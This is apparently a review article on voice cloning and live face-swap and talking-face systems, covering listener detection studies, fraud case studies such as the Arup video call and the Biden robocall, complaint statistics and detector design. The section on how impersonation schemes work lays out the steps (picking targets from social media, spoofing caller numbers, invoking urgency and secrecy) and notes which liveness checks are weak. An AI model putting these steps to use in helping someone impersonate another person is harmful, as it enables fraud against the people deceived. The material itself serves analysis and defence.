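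*StreamEval* (2026), published in October, offers a better comparison because it tested 15 live systems on the same scripted conversations. Vidu S2 Avatar came first, averaging 89 out of 100 across five measures, followed by the commercial service Tavus CVI Full with 87. Tavus had better lip timing, which passed in 94% of speech events against 85% for Vidu. Tsinghua University helped develop Vidu and is also among the institutions behind *StreamEval*, so the narrow lead deserves some caution.

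### Joining the voice and the face in a call

In a video call using a face swap, the performer speaks and moves while software alters the picture. The software passes the altered picture to the calling program through a virtual camera, which the program treats like an ordinary webcam. If the performer also uses voice conversion, the sound and picture may take different amounts of time to process, and the faster one must be delayed to keep the lips in sync with the voice.

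An audio-driven face avoids that problem because the sound comes first and the software draws the lips to fit it. AVTR-1 attaches 40 milliseconds of speech to each frame before sending them, so a slow connection can't easily separate the two. If a frame is late, the system pauses both sound and picture. When the other person interrupts, the face keeps talking for about 0.4 seconds after the voice software signals a stop, because that speech is already being produced. *Omni-LiveAvatar* (2026) uses one model to generate voice and face together, in real time on a single H200 GPU.

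### What still goes wrong

A single front-facing photograph doesn't show the side of the head, so the software has to estimate what it looks like. Training data often includes few side views. Kravtsov and colleagues, for example, kept only videos in which both faces were unobstructed and visible from the front or at a slight angle.

Firc and colleagues tested whether head turns and hands expose a live face swap. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 72 of them with one of two face-swapping tools, and a detector scored the video. The results below give the chance that a random fake received a higher suspicion score than a random genuine clip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

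| Action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Head movement seemed to make both tools' swaps easier to spot, though with six people the gain could be chance. Covering the face made FaceFusion's swaps harder to spot, probably because the researchers had turned on a feature that leaves a hand in front of the face unaltered, but they didn't run the test with it off. Asking a caller to pass a hand across the face may be a weaker check than its popularity suggests.

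Audio-driven faces have a different weakness in that they are bad at doing what someone asks. *StreamEval* gave seven systems timed requests for gestures (such as raising the right hand), poses, expressions and shifts of gaze. The best system, Vidu S2 Avatar, carried out 37% of them, and the runner-up carried out 17%. A performer wearing a swapped face can follow such requests directly.

Long takes used to reveal a fake reliably, but whether they still do depends on the system. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the similarity between the older OmniAvatar's output and its reference picture fell from 0.95 in clips of about ten seconds to 0.66 in videos of over five minutes, while Live Avatar's didn't decline. OmniAvatar's lip-timing score rose from 6.77 to 8.00 even as the face degraded, which is another reason not to read that score as a measure of realism.

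Smaller faults remain around the mouth and eyes. *CatPortrait* (2026) found occasional unnatural mouth shapes in Hallo and odd-looking eyes in X-Portrait, a movement-transfer system, although it was comparing both with its own system. Gaze can also reveal a fake, but *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) warns that a program that checks gaze could mistake people with a squint for fakes.

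### What developers release, withhold and block

When Microsoft announced VASA-1, it said it had no plans to release a demonstration or product until it was certain people would use the technology responsibly. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that others could misuse it for impersonation and reported that their own detector identified VASA-1 videos with 97.8% accuracy. VASA-1 is not among the 38 models tested in *StreamEval*.

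One developer's decision to withhold its system hasn't kept talking-face synthesis scarce. In 2026, Kravtsov and colleagues released AVTR-1's trained model, renderer and server software, withholding only the training videos. The system runs in real time on an RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card. The two face-swapping tools used in Firc and colleagues' experiment are also open source. Withholding a system delays impersonators only until another developer publishes something similar, which in this case took about two years at most.

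A hosted service can still control whose face it animates. Tavus and one other service in *StreamEval* offered only their own ready-made faces through the interfaces tested, though not necessarily for safety reasons. Custom faces are the feature an impersonator needs most, but the benchmark adds five points to the score of any system that accepts them, on the grounds that customisation is essential to a digital human.

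OpenAI launched its video app Sora in September 2025. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) recounts that the company had to crack down on videos of public figures, including Michael Jackson. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was ending Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the closing dates, both now past, as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the interface that other software used.

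The reason the Sora app closed is less clear. The OECD's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora App After Deepfake Harms and Backlash* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the decision to non-consensual videos. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus and save computing power. Because OpenAI itself cited resources, the closure is poor evidence that developers will withdraw a tool because it harms the people it copies.

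Pressure from film studios had a more specific effect on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. After its video generator Seedance 2.0 produced many clips with digital doubles of film stars, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, demanded in February 2026 that it stop. The two sides later signed an agreement on protecting film and television property, according to *Как Голливуд заставил создателей TikTok защищать лица Брэда Питта и Тома Круза*, from the Russian film site Фильм Про. *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, from the gaming site PlayGround.ru, describes a test in which the next version blocked attempts to use Hollywood material. Even if that holds up, it protects people whom a studio has reason to defend, not private individuals such as Deborah Del Mastro's daughter, who have no trade association to act for them.

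YouTube offers creators a tool for finding and reporting unauthorised AI likenesses of themselves, and TikTok was testing one in July 2026 (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*). Both tools work after a video is published, so neither would help with a private video call.

Any safeguard that looks for a particular face also needs a threshold for how close a match counts. In November 2026 the studio of the Chinese actor Peng Yuchang complained about a video whose character closely resembled him in face and voice. Jiang (2026) explains in *AI face blending makes it harder to trace unauthorized use, expert warns* that face blending converts several faces into lists of numbers, mixes them in chosen proportions and draws a new face from the result. Such a face has no single source picture, so a filter built to catch copies of Peng might let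 it through even though viewers recognise him.

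## Whether people can tell a copy from the original

Someone who hears a familiar voice on the phone can judge whether it is human or synthetic, and whether it belongs to the person it sounds like. Most experiments test the first judgement, but an impersonator depends more on the second, and a copy can pass one test and fail the other.

A human mimic's voice is real human speech, but listeners can still mistake it for another person's. In *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers*, listeners could tell celebrities from their impersonators better than chance, but they mistook two of the twelve impersonators for the real celebrity more than half the time. Conversely, Sarah Ezekiel's friends can know that a machine produces her speech and still recognise the voice as hers.

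In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues asked 2,215 people to tell real political speeches from fabricated ones. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), participants found the fabrications harder to spot when software supplied the voice than when an actor did. The actor presumably sounded less like the politician.

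### Is it the same person?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some of the voices were synthetic. When a pair contained a real voice and its clone, listeners said it was the same person about 80% of the time.

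In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a much larger test, with 1,290 listeners and 124,876 judgements. The genuine recordings came from interviews and podcasts with 100 public figures, and the clones came from Cartesia's Sonic 3, a commercial system.

| Pair of clips | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two genuine recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
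| A genuine recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Genuine recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Both the clones and the genuine recordings seem far less convincing in the second study. Tang and Groh took their genuine recordings from different interviews, and people sound different from one interview to the next. When both clips came from the same recording, 91% of responses were "same". A fairer measure places the clone's score on a scale from the stranger's score (0%) to the real person's (100%). This gives (59 − 26) / (69 − 26), or 77%, for Tang and Groh, and (83 − 11) / (100 − 11), or 81%, for Barrington and colleagues. Medians and averages aren't strictly comparable, but the two studies agree much better on this measure than on their headline figures.

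Individual clones varied widely around the averages. In 26% of Tang and Groh's 400 clone pairs, most listeners rejected the clone, and in another 16% the vote was tied. An impersonator can generate several versions and keep the best one.

Tang and Groh also compared similarity scores computed by speech software with listeners' judgments. Among pairs with high scores, listeners accepted synthetic voices less often than would be expected from the results for genuine recordings. Such scores, which are used to rank cloning models, therefore probably overstate how much the best clones sound like their targets to listeners, although nearly all the synthetic voices in this test came from one company.

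### Is it a human being?

Barrington and colleagues gave a separate group of 300 listeners one clip at a time and asked whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the genuine recordings. The two groups were different listeners, although Yang and colleagues describe them as the same, so these figures can't be used to calculate how often one listener would accept a clone both as human and as the right person.

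Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners judged voice clones to be human almost as often as real speakers. They cloned 40 speakers from about four minutes of audio each, then played 50 listeners one sentence from each clone and each real speaker. The listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real speakers 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the researchers had removed breaths and other noises from every clip, which took away some of what makes real speakers sound human.

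In another of their experiments, 50 different listeners heard the same 40 genuine recordings mixed with AI voices that copied nobody. Listeners called these invented voices human only 41% of the time, and the genuine recordings 81% of the time. Trust in the genuine recordings differed by 19 points between the two experiments, depending on the fakes mixed in with them. When one test included all three kinds of voice, listeners called real speakers human 72% of the time, clones 70% and invented voices 39%.

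People seem to judge a voice partly by comparing it with others they have just heard, so it is risky to treat any of these percentages as a fixed measure of human ability.

### Falling trust in real speech

For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online game. In each round, the player listened to one clip as often as they liked and decided whether it was real or fake. The game then revealed the answer. The fakes came from 138 systems, compared with 13 in a 2021 edition that had 472 players.

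| Clips judged correctly | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Müller and Choong conclude that people haven't become worse at hearing the signs of synthesis, only more suspicious of everything. Their figures don't support the first claim. Players who call more clips fake should catch more fakes, even if they are no better at hearing the signs, but these players caught slightly fewer.

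Psychologists separate ability from suspicion with a measure called *d′* ("d prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{fakes called fake}) - z(\text{genuine clips called fake})$$

Here *z* turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means that the listener can't tell real clips from fakes. Applied to the overall percentages, the formula gives 0.61 − (−0.60), or 1.21, for 2021 and 0.56 − (−0.36), or 0.92, for 2026. Players as able as those in 2021 and as suspicious as those in 2026 would have caught about 80% of the fakes. The 2026 players caught 71%, so the fakes had become harder to spot, and the players' extra suspicion made up for most of the resulting drop in the share they caught.

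The results by type of system support this. Players spotted 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services and 65.9% of those from systems that predict audio codes one after another, such as VALL-E, compared with 75.4% for an older family of systems that turn text into a spectrogram. The overall average can stay level while the best systems improve, because the collection still contains many systems whose fakes are easy to spot, which an impersonator has no reason to use. But players also caught 76.8% of the fakes from flow models, which are fairly recent, so a system's age doesn't fully explain the differences.

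It is less clear how much trust in real speech has fallen. The genuine clips in the two editions came from different collections, and some may have sounded odder. Mai, Bray and colleagues had already found similar levels of distrust in *Warning* (2023). They tested 529 people, and those who heard one clip at a time recognised 73% of the fakes but only 67.8% of the genuine clips. They suspected that telling participants about deepfakes had made them sceptical. Lavan and colleagues' results suggest that better fakes in the game would also lower trust in the genuine clips beside them. The players did distrust genuine clips, but this is weak evidence that people trust an ordinary phone call less than they did in 2021.

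If people did carry this distrust over to their calls, they would reject many genuine ones. Suppose ten calls in a thousand are fake and someone judges them all as accurately as the 2026 players did. That person would catch seven of the fakes but reject about 355 genuine calls, or roughly 50 for every fake caught. A rejected caller might be a daughter who really has had an accident and is ringing from a stranger's phone. Müller and Choong also warn that even genuine recordings would lose value as evidence in court and in journalism.

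### Talking faces

*BabelFake* reports the most useful recent test of talking-face video because it used current systems. Fluent speakers of the languages in the videos rated each clip on a four-point scale from real to fake. They rated 87.6% of the real videos as real or probably real. For the fakes, that share ranged from 10.9% for PersonaLive, which animates a portrait, to 50% for the face-swapping tools InSwapper and CanonSwap. It was between 38% and 44% for three systems that replace the lips in an existing video.

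Viewers therefore still accepted real videos far more often than the best fakes, whereas Lavan and colleagues' listeners barely distinguished real voices from clones. The sound was part of the reason. When the fake video kept genuine audio, the share of viewers it deceived rose from 27% to 67% for the lip-replacement system LatentSync and from 38% to 63% for KeySync, another such system. An impersonator usually wants the target to say something new, so can rarely use genuine audio. But if the voice gave many of these fakes away, a better voice clone could make the same faces more convincing.

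Larger studies tend to use older fakes. The 1,901 students in *Is this real?* rated 70 ten-second videos from a collection made for an earlier detection contest. Results also vary widely from clip to clip. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 viewers judged 73.3% of fake videos correctly overall but only 46.3% in one selected subset. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same people on faces and voices and found that skill at detecting one does not carry over to the other.

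### Does it follow that people will be deceived?

Reports of these experiments often move quickly from "people can't tell" to "people will be fooled". Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A clone sounds like the person it copies.
2. People can't hear that it is synthetic.
3. Someone who can't hear that a voice is synthetic will believe that the person is really speaking.
4. Therefore, people who receive a call from a clone will be deceived.

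The first premise is true of many clones but not all, at least when the listener doesn't know the speaker well. The second is nearly true of good clones reading single sentences, but it's too strong as a general claim, because in most experiments people do somewhat better than guessing.

The third premise is the weakest because a caller's voice comes with a phone number, a story and a request. Any of these may seem wrong, and the listener can hang up and call the real person. Deception doesn't depend on the first two premises either. For example, Deborah Del Mastro may have heard a stranger weeping rather than a cloned voice.

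The experiments also differ from real calls in ways that could make people seem better or worse at detecting fakes than they would be at home.

**Familiar voices.** The evidence is divided on whether people detect clones of familiar voices more accurately. Most experiments test people on strangers' voices. In Tang and Groh's study, listeners failed to pick the speaker's name from a list of four in 78% of trials. One would expect such experiments to underestimate how well a mother could detect a clone of her daughter's voice. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 28 Spanish listeners, who were right about 76.7% of clips when they knew the celebrity's voice and 73.9% when they didn't. It cites an earlier survey that found a much larger difference, with accuracy of about 80% for familiar voices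 and 50% for unfamiliar ones. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews such studies and describes one in which people who knew a professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice only 37% of the time.

People seem to notice something different about a clone of a friend's voice. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* used clones of the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Those who knew a voice rated its clone as less trustworthy than the recording, or about the same, while strangers tended to prefer the clone. However, participants were only rating their impressions, and slight unease about a voice may not be enough to make someone hang up.

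Many experiments use short clips of someone reading aloud, so they underestimate how well people can detect a clone in a long conversation. López-Jareño and colleagues' listeners judged 74.5% of Spanish interview clips correctly but only 57.5% of Spanish audiobook clips. Barrington and colleagues also found that people were more accurate with longer and unscripted clips, and they suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. This works only if the clone has to answer, and in Del Mastro's call a man did nearly all the talking while the voice she took for her daughter's said very little.

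People are probably worse at detecting cloned voices over the phone than in experiments, where participants usually hear clean recordings and can often replay them. Gohsen and colleagues list the clues that people say they use, which include echo, recording quality and an odd balance of frequencies. A phone line can hide or imitate all of these.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing how emotion affects people's ability to tell AI voices from human ones. The researchers had two AI voices and two men perform scam scripts, both calmly and urgently. The 22 listeners judged only 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. They relied on pauses and filler words, but the researchers had written the same ones into the human and AI scripts. With so few voices, the low score may reflect these four performances more than scam calls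 in general. None of the voices was a clone of someone the listener knew.

Fear could also leave a listener with less attention for the voice. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a light memory task while they listened to cloned newsreaders, and in general the task didn't make them less accurate. But a memory task is a poor substitute for believing that a child is in danger, so the experiments probably overestimate listeners' accuracy here too, though nobody has measured by how much.

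In almost every test where people judge whether a voice is human, researchers tell them that some clips are fake. In *Avatars versus the people*, participants who had to sort still pictures of faces into photographs and computer-made avatars were right 87.4% of the time, but only 28% had noticed without being told that there were any avatars. Voices may differ from faces, but a person who answers the phone has usually had no warning. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, viewers who received a warning were much more likely to think that a deepfake video was fake.

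However, being suspicious does not mean that people can tell a deepfake from a real video. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which people who watched only authentic videos reported something unusual almost as often as those whose set included a deepfake. When asked to pick the fake out of five videos, 21.6% succeeded, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

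On an ordinary day, people have no warning that a call may be fake, so they would catch fewer fakes than they do in experiments, but they would also turn away fewer genuine callers.

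## How impersonation schemes work and how often they are reported

A caller who uses a cloned voice also chooses the story, the phone number displayed and how long the listener has to think. Most of these tactics are older than voice cloning. McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023) treats the cloned-voice call to a family member as an updated version of the "grandparent" scam, in which a stranger claims to be a grandchild in trouble.

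### The stages of a scheme

An impersonator first needs someone to copy and someone who will act on that person's word. According to the SANS Institute's *Phantom Voices* (2024), a newsletter on security awareness, attackers often study both people on social media to learn whom the target trusts and which emotions are likely to sway them. In a company, the obvious choice is to copy a senior executive who has spoken in public and target a finance worker.

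The reference sample often comes from the same social media pages. In McAfee's survey of seven countries, 53% of adults said they shared their voice online at least once a week.

An impersonator has to explain why the person being impersonated needs help now. When McAfee asked people whether they would send money after a voice message from a friend or relative, 48% said they would for a car accident or breakdown, 47% for a robbery and 43% for a lost phone or wallet, though people are poor judges of what they would do. The impersonator can also use an accident to explain why the voice sounds strange, or a lost phone to explain why the number is unknown.

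Falsifying the caller number, known as spoofing, removes the need for that excuse. *Spoofing Against Spoofing (2023)* explains that once the network where a call begins accepts a false number, the networks that carry the call onwards do not check it. If the number belongs to someone in the listener's contacts, the phone will usually display that person's name. Hijacking a messaging account has much the same effect.

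Urgency and secrecy keep the listener from checking. Arshad recounts that the man who called Deborah Del Mastro asked whether anyone was with her, told her not to speak and ordered her out of the house. In a company, calling a deal "confidential" can have the same effect, because an employee who believes it is secret won't ask a colleague about it. The impersonator then asks for a payment that is hard to reverse, such as cash wired abroad or transfers split among several bank accounts.

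Voice cloning changes one part of this sequence. In the older grandparent scam, the caller had to claim to be the grandchild and hope the listener believed it. With a cloned voice, listeners can feel they have recognised the caller for themselves. A few seconds of the cloned voice may be enough to convince them, after which someone posing as a kidnapper or lawyer can take over the call.

A cloned voice doesn't give the caller any knowledge of the person being impersonated, though. McAfee quotes a man who asked a caller posing as his grandchild when they had last spoken to grandma. The caller said two weeks ago, but she had been dead for years.

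### Four cases and the evidence for a clone

The cases below involve a relative, a company executive, government officials and a president. The evidence that someone used synthetic speech or video varies widely from case to case.

**A relative in trouble.** Police in Martinez were still investigating Del Mastro's call in October 2026, and she did not expect to get her $5,400 back. So far, the only evidence that the voice was cloned is that she recognized it.

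**A company video call.** In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an e-mail in the name of the chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. It invited him to a group video call about confidential transactions. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that he made 15 transfers to five local accounts within a week. The transfers totalled about US$25.6 million.

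The police believed that the fraudsters had built the video in this case from public clips of the officer and recorded it in advance, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024. The employee and the fraudster never interacted during the meeting. The fake officer gave his instructions, the fraudster ended the call on a pretext, and the remaining orders came by instant message. This account contradicts the common claim that the case proves fraudsters can hold a live conversation behind someone else's face.

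The fake therefore had to look right only for a short time and did not have to answer questions. However, The Standard's account of an early police briefing also mentions one-to-one video calls with staff, which the later reply leaves out. The evidence for synthetic media is the police investigation and a statement from Arup, quoted in HRD's *Firm targeted by HK$200-million deepfake incident in Hong Kong revealed*, that "fake voices and images were used". In May 2024 an employee of another multinational spent nearly 30 minutes on a video call with a fake chief financial officer and sent almost HK$4 million. The police believed that this fraudster, too, had played altered public footage.

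**Impersonated officials.** Between November 2023 and May 2024, Hong Kong police recorded 21 deepfake clips of government officials or celebrities. Police say such clips are used to promote suspicious investments. The platforms removed all 21, and nobody had reported losing money as a direct result. In the United States, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists a May 2025 warning about a messaging campaign that impersonated senior officials, and a second warning issued in December because the impersonation was continuing.

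An official can watch a published clip and deny having said the words, although the denial doesn't establish how the clip was made. A private voice message is harder to investigate, because it can be examined only if the recipient kept it.

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling company placed 9,581 calls with a recorded message in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. The message urged Democrats to save their vote for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the FCC, the American telecommunications regulator, traces the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Kramer wrote the script, which included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. An acquaintance produced the audio with ElevenLabs' software for $150.

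Kramer chose a caller number that belonged to a former state party chair who was running a campaign for Biden in the same primary. He told investigators that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a call from their own state.

The evidence that the voice was cloned is very strong in this case. The FCC had the e-mails to which the acquaintance attached two versions of the audio, the payment records and Kramer's own account in an interview. The audio-security firm Pindrop also concluded that the voice came from ElevenLabs' software, but the other evidence was sufficient without that analysis. Kramer's later acquittal does not cast doubt on the clone. Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that Kramer admitted orchestrating the message, and that the charges were voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

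### A staged call

These cases can't show how often a cloned voice succeeds, because calls that fail rarely come to anyone's attention. *You Creep! It Really Worked! (2025)* staged such calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair let their voice be cloned, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers found that the combination of voice and number was highly persuasive. Participants thought it would work best in a family emergency, and a code word was the only immediate defence they could see.

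Only seven people received a call, too few to estimate a success rate. If five of them had complied, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, would run from 29% to 96%. Even if all seven had complied, the interval would start at 59%. The calls also combined a familiar voice with a trusted phone number, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed.

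The phone number shown to the recipient may matter a good deal. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues made scam calls to 3,000 people at a university without warning them and without using cloned voices. Some recipients entered Social Security digits and then answered a follow-up survey. They said the company's caller ID had helped convince them, according to ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019).

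Even a small study can disprove the claim that close relatives and friends always notice a clone, because it only needs to find a few who didn't.

Zhang, Xian and Schaub (2025), in *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, suggest that closeness does offer some protection. They interviewed seven people who had encountered what they believed was deepfake fraud. The participants were most vulnerable to copies of people they knew moderately well, such as a former classmate or a co-worker. One woman immediately recognised a video of her sister as fake, but she was watching a video and did not face a staged emergency. The disagreement is hard to settle because the evidence consists of only seven interviews on one side and seven calls on the other.

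### What the complaint figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center labelled 22,364 complaints from 2025 as AI-related, with losses of $893,346,472. That is 2.2% of the complaints it received and 4.3% of the losses.

The FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI, so neither figure measures impersonation. The complaint may involve a cloned voice, but it may also involve a fake profile or chat software that conducts thousands of conversations at once. A complaint about a bogus "AI trading" app would presumably count as well.

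| Complaints mentioning AI, 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million |
| Confidence and romance, including relatives in distress | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Technical support | 574 | $19.5 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million |
| Business e-mail compromise, which includes fake executives | 135 | $30.3 million |

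Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI puts losses to distress scams, the kind closest to Del Mastro's call, at just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of the AI total. The FBI does not make clear whether that figure covers all distress scams or only those in which the victim mentioned AI. A fake kidnapping might also be counted as extortion, since each complaint gets only one crime type. But adding all losses from AI-related extortion would raise the distress-scam figure to only about $8 million.

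The crime types in the FBI's full AI table add up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million. That is 8,868 complaints and $95 million less than the FBI's AI totals, and the FBI doesn't explain the difference.

People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each. They may have more savings to lose. Complaint records don't include people who received a call and hung up, so the records can't show whether older people are easier to deceive.

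Hong Kong police count much more narrowly. They began separate statistics on deepfake fraud in 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024: the two video calls, and a gang that used face-swapping software to apply for loans in stolen names. The two calls cost HK$204 million but made up only about one in 6,500 of the 13,097 online frauds that the South China Morning Post reports for the first five months of 2024. In the FBI's figures, about one complaint in 45 mentions AI. The years differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. The legislator who prompted the government's reply had cited a study that reportedly found ten times as many deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2024 as a year earlier, while the police received one case in that quarter.

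### Errors in both directions

Complaint figures can overstate cloning because victims have to guess whether they heard a clone, and understate it because a person who hears a good clone may have no reason to mention AI. In investment fraud, total losses were more than $8 billion, and victims mentioned AI in cases with losses of $632 million. The FBI takes the difference as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. That may be true, but the same difference would appear if most of these frauds didn't use AI.

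Many victims never report the fraud. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026), a survey by the American organisation for older people, found that 25% of fraud victims told local police and 14% told the FBI or the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports similar shares from another survey. It also cites earlier research in which 75% of victims said one reason they didn't report was that it wouldn't help them get their money back.

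Multiplying the FBI's numbers by seven would probably overstate total losses. People who lose more are probably more likely to report it, so unreported cases are likely to involve smaller losses on average than recorded ones.

Surveys avoid this problem because they also reach people who never complained. Gallup (2026) questioned a nationally representative sample of 5,173 American adults and found that 6% had personally been scammed in 2025. The Stop Scams Alliance and Gallup (2026) estimate from this survey that scams had 15 million victims and caused losses of about $68 billion, more than three times the FBI's total for all internet crime. Arshad adds that 12% of the scams in the survey involved AI or a deepfake. If each victim had suffered one scam, there would have been about 1.8 million such cases, or 80 times the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI.

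However, 6% of the sample is only about 310 people, and 12% of their scams comes to a few dozen answers. The median loss was $500, while the average implied by the totals is about $4,500, so a few very large losses account for much of the $68 billion. The victims were also guessing whether AI was involved. The survey is good evidence that most scams don't lead to a complaint, but weak evidence of how many used a cloned voice.

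### One in four, and 77%

The most widely repeated figures on voice-clone fraud come from McAfee, which sells scam-protection software. In April 2023, a market research firm surveyed 7,054 adults online in seven countries, asking whether they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice scam. Ten per cent said they had and 15% said someone they knew had, which together give the often-quoted figure of "one in four".

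The 15% can't be a count of victims, because if a grandmother tells a dozen relatives about one call, all of them can truthfully answer yes. The 10% is closer to a measure of exposure, but "experienced" could include people who hung up at once. It is also unclear how respondents knew the voice was a clone, since 70% of those surveyed said they couldn't tell a cloned voicemail from a real one or weren't sure they could.

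The second figure, that 77% of victims lost money, seems to leave out people who saw through the scam. McAfee doesn't say how many people it counted as victims, but its American fact sheet gives losses for people who had "fallen for" a voice scam. If the 77% was calculated the same way, it shows little more than that people who believe a demand for money usually pay, and it doesn't measure how susceptible people are to the scam. Entrepreneur nevertheless applied the figure in a headline to everyone who receives such a call.

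That can't be right. In the United States, 14% of respondents said that a voice scam had happened to them. If 77% of those had lost money, about 11% of American adults would have lost money to cloned voices by April 2023. Gallup's figure for scams of every kind in all of 2025 is 6%. The Pew Research Center found that 21% of Americans had ever lost money to an online scam or attack, so voice clones would account for about half of those victims within a few months of the tools becoming widespread.

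McAfee's later results add to the doubt. In its *State of the Scamiverse* (2026), one in ten Americans say they have experienced a voice-clone scam. The share of people who have *ever* experienced something shouldn't fall from 14% to 10% in under three years while the technology spreads. More likely, the samples or questions differed, or people weren't sure what they had experienced.

### Harm beyond the money

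Del Mastro believed for hours that a cartel was holding her daughter. She would have been just as frightened if she had never found a shop that could wire the money, but her case would have added nothing to the FBI's loss figures.

Victims can remain distressed after the call ends. In the Gallup survey, 73% of adults whose household had experienced a scam said it had harmed their mental health or wellbeing, though the figure covers scams of all kinds. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees described anxiety, insomnia and continuing self-blame. The researchers recruited them from 336 people who answered a screening survey and didn't verify that any of the fakes were synthetic, so the interviews can't show how common these effects are. Self-blame may be one reason so few victims report what happened.

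Some interviewees no longer wanted to rely on a voice or video as proof of identity, which could make them doubt genuine calls too.

Impersonation can also affect third parties who never speak to the impersonator. Kramer's message gave thousands of voters the former party chair's number to ring if they wanted no more calls. Its advice also undermined the campaign the former chair was running. The League of Women Voters, an American group that promotes voting, had to work quickly to undo the damage.

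The person impersonated may also lose the trust of the person deceived. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees had seen a suspicious video of a friend. The friend insisted it was a deepfake, but the interviewee didn't believe it, and the friendship ended.

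## Detecting whether speech or video is synthetic

A detector is a program that classifies a recording or video as synthetic or genuine. It doesn't check who is speaking, so a good mimic or an old voicemail played over the phone will get past it. It can also miss a fake or flag a genuine recording. King expects every detector to flag some genuine speech.

Most detectors give each clip a score and flag the clips that score above a threshold. Suppose a detector scores 100 genuine clips and 100 fakes. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 12 of the genuine clips and misses 4 of the fakes. At 0.9 it flags only 2 genuine clips but misses 15 fakes. At 0.7 it makes 7 errors of each kind, so its equal error rate is 7%. Random guessing gives 50%. A rate above 50% means that the detector tends to give genuine clips higher scores than fakes.

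The equal error rate makes detectors easy to compare, but it relies on a threshold that researchers choose after seeing the right answers, while anyone who uses a detector has to set the threshold beforehand. Chou, Zhu and Koppisetti (2026), in *ICLAD*, fixed it at 0.5 for Wav2Vec2-AASIST, the strongest specialised detector in their comparison, and cut all clips to four seconds. The detector labelled 87% of clips correctly in a collection based on studio speech, but only 50% in SpoofCeleb, which has more realistic recordings. Its macro F1 score on SpoofCeleb was 0.334, and a program that put every clip in the same category would get 0.333 on an evenly balanced set, so the detector barely distinguished real from synthetic speech at that threshold.

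### From sound to score

*TEFFIC-AUDIO* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version of the usual design. The first part is a large network, w2v-BERT 2.0, that had already learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings. It turns the sound into a sequence of frames, each described by 1,024 numbers.

Clips differ in length, so the detector next condenses the frames into one fixed-length list. It computes averages over time and measures how much the numbers vary, and it learns to give some moments more weight than others. A small classifier then turns the list into a score between 0 and 1.

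During training, each clip earns a penalty that depends on its score *p*, and the developers adjust the whole system to reduce the average penalty:

$$\text{fake clip: } -\ln p \qquad\qquad \text{genuine clip: } -\ln(1-p)$$

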